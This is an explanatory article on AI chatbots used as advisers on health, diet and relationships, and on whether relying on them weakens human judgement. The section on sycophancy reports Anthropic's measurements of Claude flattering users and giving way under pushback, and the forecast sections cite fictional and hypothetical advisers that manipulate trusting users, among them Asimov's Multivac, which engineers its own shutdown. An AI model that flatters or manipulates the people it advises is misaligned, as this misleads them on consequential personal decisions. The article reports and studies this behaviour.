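# AI advisers on health, diet and relationships, and their effect on human judgement

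## What an AI adviser is and who uses one

An AI adviser is a general-purpose AI system, usually a chatbot, that a person asks what to think or do about their own life. The question might be whether to see a doctor about a rash, what to cook for someone with kidney disease, or whether to answer a former partner's message. The same systems also translate letters and write computer code, and are advisers only when someone asks them for advice. More than a billion people use the best-known one, ChatGPT, according to *From asking to doing* (2026), a summary of usage data by OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

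Writers imagined AI advisers long before anyone could build one. They described advisers with broad knowledge and skill in argument that fitted their guidance to each person, and many feared that people with access to one would stop judging for themselves. Whether that fear is justified depends on how good the advice is, whether people follow it, whether they can check it, whether judgement weakens without use, and what people lose even when the advice is good. All of these depend on what the adviser is and what people ask of it.

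### How a language model comes to give advice

Most AI advisers run on a language model, a mathematical function that takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every word that might come next. The chatbot uses those probabilities to pick a word, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete. The function contains billions of numbers, called weights, and training consists of adjusting them. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by economists at OpenAI and two American universities, describes the two stages in which developers often train a model.

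In the first stage, pre-training, developers run the model over an enormous body of text and adjust its weights so that it predicts each next word better. The text includes a large share of what people have written and digitised, such as textbooks, court judgments, news and forum posts. A model can reliably complete a sentence about grapefruit juice and cholesterol drugs only if its weights encode something about how the two interact. It gains its broad knowledge this way, including knowledge of divorce law and of how advice columnists reply. The text also contains many arguments, which give the model a basis for skill in arguing. Pre-training does not give the model a tendency to answer, so it may respond to a worried message about a cough by continuing the patient's story, as the text of such messages often does.

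The second stage, post-training, pushes the model towards responses that count as good. Developers may train it on questions paired with ideal answers. They may also have another model grade its responses, and adjust the weights to make highly graded responses more likely. Where a question has a known answer, as in arithmetic, they can check the response directly. No one can check an answer to "should I leave my husband?" this way, so training for personal advice has to rely on examples and grades. The grading model has usually learned from people's choices between pairs of responses, so its grades approximate human approval. People tend to approve of answers that are clear and orderly and that address objections, so this stage improves the model's skill in argument. This happens whether or not the conclusion is right, because a grader who cannot check the conclusion can still reward a well-made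 case for it.

A chatbot tailors its advice mostly by using the text that accompanies the question. It sends the earlier conversation to the model with each new message, so each reply depends on what the user has already mentioned, such as their age, their medication or last Sunday's argument. Many chatbots also keep notes from earlier conversations and add them in. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) announced a feature, launched in July 2026, that lets users in the United States connect their medical records and the data that Apple's health app collects. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, a June 2026 survey of American adults, found that 29% of those who use chatbots for health were very or extremely comfortable sharing personal health information with one, while 26% were not too comfortable or not at all comfortable.

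### How training on approval can produce sycophancy

Sycophancy is an AI's tendency to agree with and flatter the user more than the facts support. It can arise without anyone intending it. If the people whose choices shape the grades for an AI's answers like being agreed with, even slightly, then training the AI to get higher grades will also make it agree more often.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) gives the best measurements of sycophancy in ordinary use. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, ran an automatic classifier over tens of thousands of conversations in which people had asked what to do. The classifier checked whether Claude was willing to push back, hold a position under challenge, keep praise in proportion and speak frankly. It found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of the conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those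 about spirituality. Typical failures were agreeing that a partner was "definitely gaslighting" the user (manipulating them into doubting their own perceptions) based only on the user's account, and reading romantic interest into ordinary friendliness because the user hoped for it.

The rate was 18% when users pushed back against what Claude had told them and 9% when they did not, and they pushed back more often about relationships than about any other topic. Anthropic hypothesizes that training Claude to be helpful and empathetic makes it hard for the model to stay neutral when it has only one side of a story and the user pushes back, which fits the pattern. The rates are somewhat uncertain because the classifier was another Claude model and the researchers could check only a small subset of its classifications by hand.

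Developers can also train models to be less sycophantic. Anthropic wrote artificial relationship scenarios around the kinds of pushback that had made Claude sycophantic, and had a second copy of the model grade the responses against the company's written principles for Claude's behaviour. The next model, Opus 4.7, was sycophantic half as often as its predecessor on relationship questions. The two models also differed in other ways, and Anthropic does not claim to know how much of the drop the new training caused.

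So a lot depends on whose approval the training aims for. More than 260 physicians have reviewed over 700,000 example responses to health questions, according to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), and the company turns their comments into criteria for judging its models. Someone who asks about a lump wants to hear that it is probably nothing, but a doctor reviewing the answer has no such wish. It is much harder to say who should review answers about somebody's marriage.

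### What calls for judgement

Judgement means forming one's own view of what is true, right or best by weighing reasons when no rule settles the answer. Most personal decisions depend partly on facts, which a well-informed adviser may know better than the person asking, and partly on what that person cares about.

Someone who has had a headache on and off for two weeks may wonder whether to see a doctor. Nearly everything that bears on the decision is factual: what usually causes such headaches, which other signs suggest something dangerous, and how likely a doctor is to find anything. If one side of the face has suddenly drooped, a rule settles the question, and the person should call an ambulance. Otherwise, they still have to decide how large a risk would justify losing a day's pay and having an uncomfortable test, and two people with the same headache and the same odds can reasonably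 choose differently.

Much of the question of what to eat with type 2 diabetes is technical. How a bowl of rice affects blood sugar is a fact, even if it varies between people, and so is the risk of skipping a meal while on insulin. But people have to live with a diet for years. They also have to decide how much pleasure to give up for a somewhat lower risk of complications, whether to keep a religious fast, and whether to cook separately from the rest of the family. Nutritional information alone can't settle these questions, and people may give up within a month on a plan that ignores them.

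Of these decisions, whether to leave a partner depends most on values. Facts matter too, such as what legal rights each partner has to the house, whether the partner is lying about money, and whether there is a danger of violence, which can outweigh everything else. The adviser can't establish some of these facts because it can hear only one partner's account. That account can also contain a judgement, since calling a partner "controlling" already partly decides the matter. Once the facts are known, the person must still decide how much a promise matters to them, or how much loneliness they would accept for more freedom. An adviser can help them identify and compare these values, but it knows them only as well as the person has managed to express them.

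People often ask factual questions to help them make a decision, as Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues (2026) point out about Microsoft's chatbot in *How people use Copilot for Health*. A user who asks what high cholesterol means seems to want general information, but may well have a test result of their own. This makes requests for personal advice hard to count.

### How many people ask, and about what

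Published figures on the use of AI advisers vary widely depending on whether they count messages, conversations or people. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that just over 5% of ChatGPT messages are about healthcare, but one in four weekly users sends at least one such message each week.

Anthropic's report is based on a sample of a million Claude conversations from March and April 2026. The company removed repeat users, which left about 639,000 conversations. It then kept the 37,657, or roughly 6%, in which people asked what they themselves should do, leaving out requests for objective information or for opinions in general terms. Health and wellness accounted for 27% of the conversations it kept, careers for 26%, relationships for 12% and personal finance for 11%. Health guidance therefore made up about 1.6% of the 639,000 conversations, and relationship guidance about 0.7%.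 Claude has far fewer users than ChatGPT, and they are not typical of chatbot users.

Chatterji and colleagues classified about 1.1 million ChatGPT messages sent between May 2024 and June 2025, and put 29% under the heading Practical Guidance. This category covers answers fitted to the user, such as a training plan for a particular runner, and excludes facts that are the same for everybody, such as the qualifying times for a marathon. Tutoring and general how-to questions make up two thirds of the category, so most of it is not advice about how to live. Relationships and personal reflection are a separate category, with 1.9% of messages. Users were sending about 2.6 billion messages a day by June 2025, so that share comes to about 50 million messages daily.

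The proportions have changed little since. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, reports from newer OpenAI data that practical advice is now the largest category, at 28.1% of requests. It moved into first place because writing's share fell. The data, OpenAI's *Signals individual data*, run to September 2026 and cover only accounts that individuals manage themselves.

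OpenAI said in June 2026 that more than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness, and by late July it was citing more than 300 million, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *OpenAI上线ChatGPT Health* (2026). These totals include people asking about insurance and appointments as well as people asking what to do.

Costa-Gomes and colleagues studied more than 500,000 health conversations with Copilot from January 2026. Requests for general information made up 40%. Nearly one in five were about the symptoms or condition of the user or someone close to them, and the researchers think the true share of personal questions is higher. In conversations about fitness and lifestyle, the most common request, at 27%, was for meal plans, calorie targets and nutrition advice fitted to a particular goal. In one in seven conversations about symptoms and conditions, the user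 was asking on behalf of someone else, such as a child, parent or partner. EconoTimes' *OpenAI brings free ChatGPT workshops to caregivers in five US cities* reports an OpenAI estimate of more than 40 million ChatGPT messages a week in October 2026, from the United States alone, about another person's healthcare. In these cases, the values that matter may be those of someone who is not in the conversation.

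In surveys, the wording of the question matters as much as the unit. The table compares the two Pew surveys of 2026, two polls by the health research organisation KFF, and OpenAI's own survey. The earlier Pew survey is Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*. The KFF polls are *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026) and the tracking poll that KFF (2026) published in June.

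| Source | What US adults reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, February | Ever use chatbots for medical advice | 20% |
| Pew Research Center, February | Ever use chatbots for diet and fitness information | 20% |
| Pew Research Center, February | Ever use chatbots for emotional support or advice | 10% |
| Pew Research Center, June | Ever use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons | 34% |
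| Pew Research Center, June | Ever use them to work out what is causing symptoms | 25% |
| Pew Research Center, June | Ever use them to help decide whether to see a doctor | 15% |
| KFF, March | Used a chatbot for health information in the past year | 32% |
| KFF, June | Use AI tools or chatbots for health information at least monthly | 29% |
| OpenAI, January | Used AI tools for their health or healthcare in the past three months | 60% |

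Pew's figure rose from 20% to 34% in four months, but the earlier survey asked about "medical advice" while the later one offered eight specific reasons, and people who look up a lab result may not think of that as advice. OpenAI's figure is the outlier, possibly because "AI tools" includes the AI summaries at the top of search results. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that six in ten American adults read these summaries. The safer estimate is that about a third of American adults ask chatbots health questions. None of these polls asked about relationship advice as such, and the closest figure is the 10% who turn to chatbots for emotional support or advice.

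Chatbot use varies more with age than with most other traits. Gottfried and colleagues report that about half of American adults use chatbots, but roughly three quarters of those aged 65 and over never do. One in five adults under 30 gets emotional support from a chatbot, twice the share among all adults, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*. Pew also found that 48% of upper-income adults use chatbots for health, compared with 28% of lower-income adults. But one in five users surveyed by KFF gave the cost of care or trouble getting it as a major reason for using a chatbot, and that share was larger among the young and the poor.

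Anthropic found the same reason in its transcripts, where some people told Claude they were asking it because they could not afford or reach a professional. Only 22% of the people who sought guidance mentioned having also sought help from family, friends, professionals or other digital sources. The rest may have sought other help without mentioning it, and the transcripts do not show whom they would have asked without a chatbot, or what they did next.

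## What has been forecast, and the argument behind the forecasts

Forecasts about AI advisers usually combine claims about how good the advice will be, how many people will ask for it and follow it, and how this will affect them. A forecaster can be right about one of these and wrong about the others. The oldest texts are complaints about human advisers or stories about imaginary machines rather than predictions, but they contain most of the reasoning that later forecasters apply to AI.

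### Guardians and imaginary machines

In his 1784 essay *An Answer to the Question: What Is Enlightenment?*, the Prussian philosopher Immanuel Kant described people who let others think for them. A book serves as their understanding, a pastor serves as their conscience, and a physician chooses their diet. Kant wrote in the voice of such a person, "I need not think, if only I can pay." He called this condition immaturity, the inability to use one's own understanding without another's guidance. He blamed it mostly on laziness and cowardice rather than a lack of intelligence.

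Kant worried about what relying on a physician to choose a diet does to the patient, even if the physician chooses well. He argued that people who have never had to use their own understanding become unable to use it and grow fond of being guided. Even those who break free are unsteady at first because they lack practice. He thought the damage was reversible, though, because people would learn to walk alone after a few falls. He also thought that enlightenment of the public as a whole was almost inevitable if people were free to argue in public, because a few would always think for themselves, even among those who guide others, and would spread the habit.

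In *The Machine Stops*, the novelist E. M. Forster (1909) replaced the guardians with a machine. His characters live alone in underground rooms, where a worldwide Machine supplies air, food, music and conversation. Each has a copy of the Book of the Machine, which contains a Central Committee's instructions for every situation. Vashti, the main character, consults it when she is cold, has indigestion or can't think of a word. Under the book's rules, parents' duties end at the moment of birth. People come to distrust direct experience, and a popular lecturer tells them to "beware of first-hand ideas" and to learn about the French Revolution through a chain of ten commentators.

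Then the Machine begins to fail. Vashti hears a fault in her music, complains to the only committee that accepts complaints, waits, and eventually hears the noise as part of the melody. Other people get used to mouldy fruit and stinking bath water in the same way. Nobody alive understands the whole Machine, so nobody can repair it when the beds stop arriving and the air turns foul. Forster's characters notice the errors but have lost the habit of acting on them.

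The fictional system closest to today's AI advisers is Multivac, the giant computer in Isaac Asimov's 1958 story *All the Troubles of the World*. Multivac stores everything known about each of four billion people. From the age of eighteen, they must report their most private thoughts to it. In exchange, anyone can walk into a booth, type in a personal problem and get an answer within minutes. The answers are not always certain, but people know no better ones exist and have faith in them.

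That faith overrides even what people know about themselves. When officers arrest Joseph Manners for a crime he is supposedly planning, he protests that he has planned nothing, but his elder son suggests that the plan may be subconscious, because Multivac does not make mistakes. The younger son, Ben, asks Multivac how to help his father and follows its long list of directions, though he cannot see what they have to do with his question. Guards catch him just before he pulls a lever that would have disabled the computer. Multivac had arranged the affair because it wanted to die. Ben's father does go free, so in a sense the advice was good. The danger in the story comes from a very able adviser with an aim of its own, and from users who never ask it for reasons.

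Stories describe mechanisms clearly enough for researchers to look for them in real life, but they are not evidence that any of this will happen, since their writers chose the outcomes.

### Colby and Weizenbaum on computer therapy

In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by picking out key words and turning the user's statements into questions. In the same year the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and two colleagues described a similar program in *A Computer Method of Psychotherapy*. They predicted that, if the method proved beneficial, a computer shared among many users could handle several hundred patients an hour in hospitals that were short of therapists. Human therapists would design and run the system, and each would reach far more people.

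Weizenbaum replied in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*. He had been startled by how readily people confided in ELIZA. His own secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room while she typed to it. This showed that people could take to a program well before it was capable. But his main objection was that some tasks call for wisdom or for respect and understanding between people, and that nobody should give such tasks to a computer even if it could be made to do them. He distinguished deciding, which a machine can do by calculation, from choosing, which takes judgement formed by living a human life.

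Colby and Weizenbaum disagreed partly because they compared the computer with different things. Colby was thinking of patients who would otherwise see nobody, while Weizenbaum was thinking of a relationship between two people that the computer would replace. Many people now ask a chatbot because they can't afford or reach a professional, like Colby's patients. People who choose a chatbot over a friend are closer to the case that worried Weizenbaum.

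### Harari's oracle, agent and sovereign

The historian Yuval Noah Harari gave the most detailed modern forecast in *Homo Deus*, published in English in 2016. He imagined that Google could read a person's emails, medical records and DNA, and monitor their heartbeat on every date. When the person asks whether to choose John or Paul, Google recommends John, with an 87% probability that the person will be more satisfied with him in the long run. It adds that it knows the person won't like this answer, because Paul is better looking. The person gives looks a weight of 35%, but according to the statistics, looks have only a 14% effect on the long-term success of relationships.

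A prediction of satisfaction is a factual claim, and a system with enough data might become good at making it. But Google's reply also replaces the importance the person gives each consideration with the weighting that best predicts satisfaction. This corrects the person's judgement only if they want lasting satisfaction more than anything else.

Harari's health example begins with the actress Angelina Jolie, who had a preventive double mastectomy after a genetic test showed that she carried a dangerous mutation. Harari accepts that another woman with the same result might decide against the operation. He then supposes that this woman carries a second, fictional mutation that makes people underestimate danger. The adviser would then have evidence about her health and evidence that her judgement is unreliable, and it is hard to see on what basis she could overrule it. Harari expects algorithms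 to become so good that it would be "madness not to follow their advice".

His evidence for such abilities was thinner. He relied on a study of 86,220 Facebook users in which an algorithm used people's Likes to predict their answers to a personality questionnaire. It needed 10 Likes to beat a colleague's predictions, 70 to beat a friend's, 150 to beat a relative's and 300 to beat a spouse's. Harari concluded that Facebook could predict a person's opinions and desires better than their spouse could. But predicting how somebody will fill in a questionnaire is very different from predicting whom they would be happy with. He also cited Google Flu Trends, which tracked outbreaks through people's searches, as proof of what such data could do, but Google had stopped publishing those estimates in 2015 after badly overestimating flu.

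Harari expected people to hand over authority in three stages, which he illustrated with the navigation app Waze. In the first stage, Waze is an oracle, which recommends a turn and leaves the decision to the driver. Drivers who ignore its advice and get stuck in traffic learn to follow it. Once they trust Waze, they can make it an agent, for example by connecting it to a self-driving car and telling it to take the fastest route home. They still choose the goal, but nobody supervises how Waze reaches it. In the last stage, Waze becomes a sovereign, which shapes what people want and makes their decisions for them.

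Harari describes two routes to the last stage. In one, a system with far more information than its users manipulates them. The other needs no bad intent. Suppose every driver uses and trusts Waze, and one road is jammed while another is clear. If Waze shows everyone the clear road, they will all take it and jam that one too. To keep traffic moving, Waze has to show it to only some drivers. An adviser that everyone believes therefore can't always disclose the same information to everyone. This reasoning applies when users compete for something scarce, such as road space, jobs or partners, but has little bearing on questions such as whether to see a doctor about a rash.

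Harari also pointed out that a digital assistant needs to know which of its owner's conflicting wishes to serve. Someone resolves at New Year to diet and go to the gym, and a week later tells their assistant to order pizza. The assistant can obey the resolution or the request. A human friend faces the same problem, but an assistant that knows exactly how to influence its owner has much more power over the result.

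Harari may have believed all this less firmly than the book's tone suggests. In a talk on *Homo Deus*, Harari (2017) called his scenarios possibilities to take into account and "not forecasts". He also set a low bar for algorithms, which would only have to do better than the average human, who often makes terrible mistakes about careers and marriage. In an interview with Noema, *Human History 'Will End When Men Become Gods'*, he dropped even that condition. He said the superior wisdom of algorithms may well turn out to be a myth, but people will believe in it and give algorithms authority anyway.

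Harari also made a hopeful forecast in the same interview. Hundreds of millions of people have no doctor, and he predicted that someone in a Colombian village would "within a very short time" have an AI doctor on their phone that was better than the human doctors who treat the president of the United States. He expected most people to give up their privacy for such care.

Harari states his worry about judgement most plainly in another interview, Nautilus' *Yuval Noah Harari Is Worried About Our Souls*. He said that people who trust an algorithm gradually lose the ability to decide for themselves, just as people who have followed Google Maps for a couple of years no longer know their own city. Formally they still have the authority to decide, he argued, but in practice the algorithm decides. He found machines that make better decisions than people "far more frightening" than the rebellious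 robots of science fiction, because people have long understood human life as a drama of decision-making.

### Predictions from AI companies and expert panels

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said at a Federal Reserve conference in July 2025 that some young people already tell ChatGPT everything about their lives, feel unable to make a decision without it and intend to do whatever it says. He said this seemed bad to him, and would still seem bad and dangerous if ChatGPT gave better advice than any human therapist. OpenAI can see how people use ChatGPT, but Altman gave no figure for how common such reliance is.

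Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written both a hopeful forecast and a worried one. UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO's Technological Adolescence* describes the first, his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, as an optimistic blueprint for how AI might cure diseases and end poverty. Amodei predicted that powerful AI, once it exists, could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. He expected this to defeat most infectious diseases and cancers and probably to cure most mental illness. He did not think a task loses its meaning just because an AI could do it better. He also saw promise in an AI coach that would study how a person deals with others and help them become more effective. Such a coach would leave its user more capable, the opposite of the effect Kant attributed to the physician.

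In his 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei wrote that if AI continues to progress at its exponential pace, it will be better than humans at "essentially everything" within a few years. He said continued progress was not certain, but thought AI more capable than everyone might arrive in only one or two years. He also asked, without giving odds, whether people could end up "puppeted" by AI systems that watch everything they do and tell them what to do and say. Such people might live good lives, he wrote, but without freedom or pride in accomplishment.

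For a 2023 report, *The Future of Human Agency*, Pew Research Center and Elon University asked 540 experts whether, by 2035, designers will make AI systems that let people easily control most of the technology-aided decisions that matter to their lives. Of these experts, 56% said no and 44% said yes. They were volunteers, not a random sample, so the result shows only what this group thought. The question was also about whether people will be offered control, which they may not use.

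In 2025 Elon University asked about 300 experts how AI would change twelve human traits by 2035, and published the answers as *Being Human in 2035*. More of the experts expected harm than benefit for nine of the traits, including the willingness to think deeply, moral judgement and the sense of agency. They were more hopeful about curiosity, creativity and decision-making. People could think less deeply and still make better decisions with an AI's help, but worse ones without it. A question about "decision-making" does not distinguish between decisions made with AI and those made without it.

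In *Anticipating the Impact of AI on Diet and Exercise Apps*, Tadeo, Seres and colleagues (2026) looked five years ahead using the Futures Wheel, a method in which a panel writes a trend at the centre of a diagram, its direct consequences in a ring around it, and the consequences of those in an outer ring. The panel consisted of three of the paper's authors: a biologist, a behavioural economist and a communication scientist. Each first listed consequences alone, using ChatGPT and Gemini to brainstorm. Over three meetings, they then kept only the items on which all three agreed.

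Tadeo and colleagues expect food and fitness plans to become more personal and coaching to be available at any hour. This could improve people's health and their understanding of it, and help prevent chronic disease. They also expect less privacy and wider health inequalities between people with and without good access to technology.

Tadeo and colleagues describe how users might behave at three levels of adoption. At the lowest, people use AI coaching to supplement what they already do, and most early users were looking after their health anyway. At the middle level, algorithmic prompts guide daily routines, and people gradually lose the ability to regulate their own habits. At the deepest, people have partly handed over their health decisions, and those who have lost the skill of managing their own health suffer most if the system fails or is withdrawn. The paper does not estimate how likely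 any of this is. Agreement among three colleagues is weak evidence that something will happen, so the paper is best read as a description of possible outcomes.

### What had come true by late 2026

The table sorts the forecasts by claim. It lists Kant and Weizenbaum alongside the storytellers and forecasters because they warned about tendencies they believed they already saw.

| Forecaster | Kind | Ability | Uptake | Consequence |
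|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kant | Warning | The advice may be good | People gladly pay others to think | Understanding weakens, but free debate can restore it |
| Forster | Fiction | Good, then failing | Everyone | Nobody can repair the Machine |
| Asimov | Fiction | The best available | Everyone, with complete faith | The adviser uses a trusting user |
| Colby | Prediction | Useful, if tests succeed | Hundreds of patients an hour | More people get help |
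| Weizenbaum | Warning | Very low in ELIZA | People confide in it anyway | Calculation replaces judgement |
| Harari | Scenario | Better than the average person | People hand over major choices | Better health care, less ability to decide |
| Altman | Observation and warning | Perhaps better than a therapist | Some young people do whatever it says | "Bad and dangerous" even if the advice is good |
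| Amodei, 2024 | Prediction | Decades of medical progress in years | People use AI coaches | Healthier, more effective people |
| Amodei, 2026 | Prediction and warning | Better than humans at nearly everything | People may follow it constantly | A good life without freedom |
| Pew and Elon, 2023 | Expert opinion | Not asked | Not asked | 56% expect people to lack easy control |
| Elon, 2025 | Expert opinion | Not asked | Not asked | Harm to nine of twelve traits |
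| Tadeo and colleagues | Scenario | More personal advice | From supplement to partial handover | Better prevention, weaker self-regulation |

The predictions that people would ask machines for advice have been the most accurate. Colby envisaged several hundred patients an hour, and 300 million people a week now ask ChatGPT about health, an average of about 1.8 million an hour. Harari was right that people would ask machines about their health and relationships. He was partly right about privacy, since some users now connect their medical records to a chatbot, although many others are still reluctant to share such information.

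But most of the forecasts predict deference, which is stronger than asking. A person defers when they adopt an answer because the adviser gave it, without weighing the reasons. A count of questions can't show how often that happens, because someone may ask ChatGPT about a diet, argue with the reply and then eat what they were going to eat anyway. Ma, Sui and colleagues (2026) likewise point out in *User Acceptability and Adoption of AI-Generated Lifestyle Intervention Recommendations* that giving users AI advice on how to live does not mean they will accept or adopt it. They found that fewer earlier reviews had looked at acceptance than at the technology itself.

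The forecasts about AI's ability are harder to judge. Harari's forecast of an AI doctor has come true in that anyone with a phone and an internet connection can ask detailed medical questions. But this may not leave them better off than a president, whose doctors can also provide examinations and treatment. The "one or two years" in Amodei's forecast have not yet passed.

Direct tests of AI advice on diet and exercise have been inconclusive. The scoping review *Personalization of Training and Weight Reduction Using Artificial Intelligence* covers eight studies of tools ranging from chatbots to computer vision. Several found improvements in exercise, eating or weight, but one randomised trial found no significant advantage over the alternatives. Some of the studies had no comparison group, so their participants might have improved without AI. The evidence does not establish that the advice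 fails or that it works consistently, and the tools differ so much that the combined results are weak evidence about any particular chatbot.

Harari's oracle stage has arrived, and so has a limited form of the agent stage, since companies now give AI systems a goal and let them write software with little supervision. Letting a system choose one's husband would be a much larger step, and the sovereign stage remains a prediction. The claims about consequences are the least settled. The expert surveys extend to 2035, and the five years that Tadeo and colleagues considered end in 2031. Testing the claim that people lose the ability to decide requires measuring how well they decide without the adviser.

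### The displacement argument

None of these writers makes the whole case that AI advisers will end people's habit of judging for themselves. Together, their contributions form an argument with six premises. It can be called the displacement argument because in it the adviser's answers displace the user's own judgement.

- Ability: the system will advise at least as well as the sources most people can reach.
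- Uptake: people will take its answer in place of forming their own.
- Checking: they will be unable to tell when it is wrong.
- Disuse: judgement that people do not exercise weakens.
- Value: this is a loss even if the results are good.
- Scale: a few systems will advise most people, so nobody outside is left to correct them.

The conclusion is that most people will lose the ability to judge how to live, that this will leave them worse off, and that nobody will be able to correct it.

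Uptake and Disuse are central to the argument. If people stop forming their own answers, and the ability to form them fades without practice, their judgement gets worse. This decline can also reinforce itself, because people with weaker judgement are worse at spotting the adviser's mistakes and have more reason to rely on it next time, so they practise even less. Kant's account of guardians already describes this pattern. The argument does not establish how quickly the decline would happen or whether it would level off, since both depend on how strong each effect is.

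The premise Checking matters because a person who can tell good advice from bad doesn't need to accept all of it. Someone who regularly checks answers also weighs the reasons for them, and so still exercises judgement. If Checking is false, people could ask an AI about everything and remain good judges.

The argument does not depend on Ability, because people may defer to poor advice that is quick, confident or free, as the behaviour of ELIZA's users suggests. But if Ability holds, people who refuse the advice will make worse decisions. Suppose that every decision has two options, that the adviser picks the better one 80 times in 100, and that a person deciding alone picks it 60 times. Somebody who insists on deciding alone to stay in practice will then make twice as many bad choices, 40 in every 100 instead of 20.

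Such a person might hope to do better still by listening to the adviser and overruling it when it is wrong. But overruling a right answer loses as much as overruling a wrong one gains, and this adviser gives four right answers for every wrong one. Overruling it therefore helps only if the person is more than four times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one. If *q* is the share of answers that are right, the ratio must exceed *q*/(1 − *q*). This threshold rises as the adviser improves, reaching 19 when it is right 95% of the time. The calculation assumes that the person and the adviser agree about which option is better, which is reasonable for a question about a rash but much less so for one about a marriage.

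So the displacement argument contains two separate worries. The first is that a bad adviser's mistakes or hidden aims will harm people who cannot detect them. This worry depends on Uptake and Checking, and Disuse makes it worse. It does not depend on Value, because everyone counts bad results as a loss. Asimov's Multivac is an example, and so is an adviser that agrees with an angry husband because agreement earned approval in training.

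The other worry is that people lose something by relying on an adviser even when its advice is good. The loss lies in how they come by the results, not in the results themselves, so this worry depends mostly on Value and very little on Checking. Altman's unease about excellent advice and Amodei's picture of people who live well as puppets are both examples. A purer one is *The Whispering Earring*, a short story by the blogger Scott Alexander about an earring whose advice is always right. Critics of the earring have to explain what is wrong with following advice that works, and Kant's ideal of people who govern themselves by their own reason might help them do so.

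The two worries call for different remedies. Making the advice more accurate and less flattering reduces the danger from a bad adviser, but it also means that people lose more by refusing a good one. Evidence that chatbots give poor advice therefore supports only part of the argument, and evidence that they give excellent advice does not refute it.

When many people defer to AI, the loss of individual judgement becomes a public problem. If only one person in a family defers to an AI, the others can object when it goes wrong. Kant's hope for the public rested on the few who think for themselves, and Forster's story shows what happens when no one understands the system. A few companies now supply most of the chatbots people use, but their users also get advice from friends, doctors and websites. The argument's premise about scale holds only if those other sources stop giving advice or begin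 to repeat what the chatbots say.

The hopeful forecasters mostly accept Ability but disagree with later parts of the argument. Colby expected machines to add to the help that people get from one another. Amodei's coach would exercise its user's abilities, so Disuse would not apply. Harari, who did much to spread the worried forecast, has doubts about Value. When Noema's interviewer suggested that a successful technological utopia would destroy human autonomy and dignity, Harari said that humanists tend to think so, "but maybe not", and called it "an open question".

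## What it means to defer to an adviser

The displacement argument holds only if people accept an adviser's answers instead of forming their own. But someone who follows a chatbot's advice may have thought it through and agreed with it, in which case the advice has not replaced their own judgement. Testing whether people defer in this way requires a precise definition of deference and a way to observe it.

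### Deferring, consulting and being persuaded

A person defers to an adviser when they accept its answer because the adviser gave it, instead of weighing the reasons themselves. Suppose a man who sleeps badly asks a chatbot for help, and it advises him to stop drinking coffee after lunch. He defers if his only reason for concluding that he should stop is that the chatbot advised it.

Someone who asks an adviser what affects sleep is consulting it if they then weigh the reply against what they know about their own sleep and how much they enjoy an afternoon coffee. In *Moral Testimony*, the philosopher Hills (2013) draws a similar distinction for moral questions, between critically assessing somebody's advice and basing one's own judgement purely on theirs.

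A man who sleeps badly asks a chatbot for advice, and it tells him to give up coffee. He is persuaded, rather than deferring, if the reply explains that caffeine stays in the body for hours and he sees that this would account for his bad nights. The chatbot caused his belief, but he now holds it for a reason of his own. Howell's *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference* (2012), which imagines an app that answers moral questions, defines deference by what sustains a belief rather than by what prompted it. One test is to suppose the man learns that the chatbot had mixed up his question with somebody else's. If he was persuaded, he still has the fact about caffeine as a reason to give up coffee, but if he deferred, he has no reason left.

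A person can hear a reason without being persuaded by it. Hills treats understanding as a set of abilities, including explaining the conclusion in one's own words and reaching the right conclusion in a similar case. Suppose a chatbot tells a woman that her partner is controlling because he reads her messages, and she accepts this. She should be able to explain why his reading them matters, and to see that it would matter less if the couple had agreed to share a phone. She is still taking the chatbot's word for it if she can only repeat what it said.

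In *Between Past and Future* (1961), the political theorist Hannah Arendt held that authority is incompatible with persuasion, because a person who argues treats the listener as an equal. A chatbot's replies blur this contrast because they usually contain arguments, but a user can accept the verdict without assessing them. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports an experiment in which the chatbot's advice influenced people's moral judgments whether or not it came with a justification. Advice without a justification contains no argument to persuade anyone, so the people it influenced either deferred to it or took it as a prompt to think again.

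Following advice also differs from deferring, because it concerns only what a person does. If the man with insomnia gives up coffee because the machine at work broke, he follows the chatbot's advice without deferring to it. He can also defer to the chatbot but not follow its advice, if he believes it and still drinks coffee.

Trust is an attitude to a source, whereas deference concerns a particular answer. Many philosophers think that people can trust only other people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an alarm clock that breaks, which may disappoint its owner but can't betray them. *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, by the philosopher Nguyen, describes another form of trust, which people can also have in objects. It consists of relying on something without questioning whether it is reliable, as walkers do on firm ground. In a muddy field full of gopher holes,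 they have to rely on the ground without trusting it, so they test it before each step.

People can defer to a source while doubting it. A patient with doubts about the only doctor in town may accept the diagnosis because there is no better source. Someone can also trust a friend completely and still want to hear her reasons. But Nguyen's unquestioning trust makes deference easy, since a person who no longer wonders whether a source is right has little cause to examine its reasons.

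### Four hard cases

A driver who follows a satellite navigator's instruction to turn left may have no opinion about whether left is the better way. Similarly, Howell gives the example of wearing whichever shirt his wife recommends without forming a belief about which looks best. He calls this active deference, as opposed to deference in belief. Adopting an answer must therefore include acting as though it were true. In this sense the driver does defer, though only about the route. A local driver who turns left because she knows the other road passes a school at closing time takes the recommended route without deferring to the navigator.

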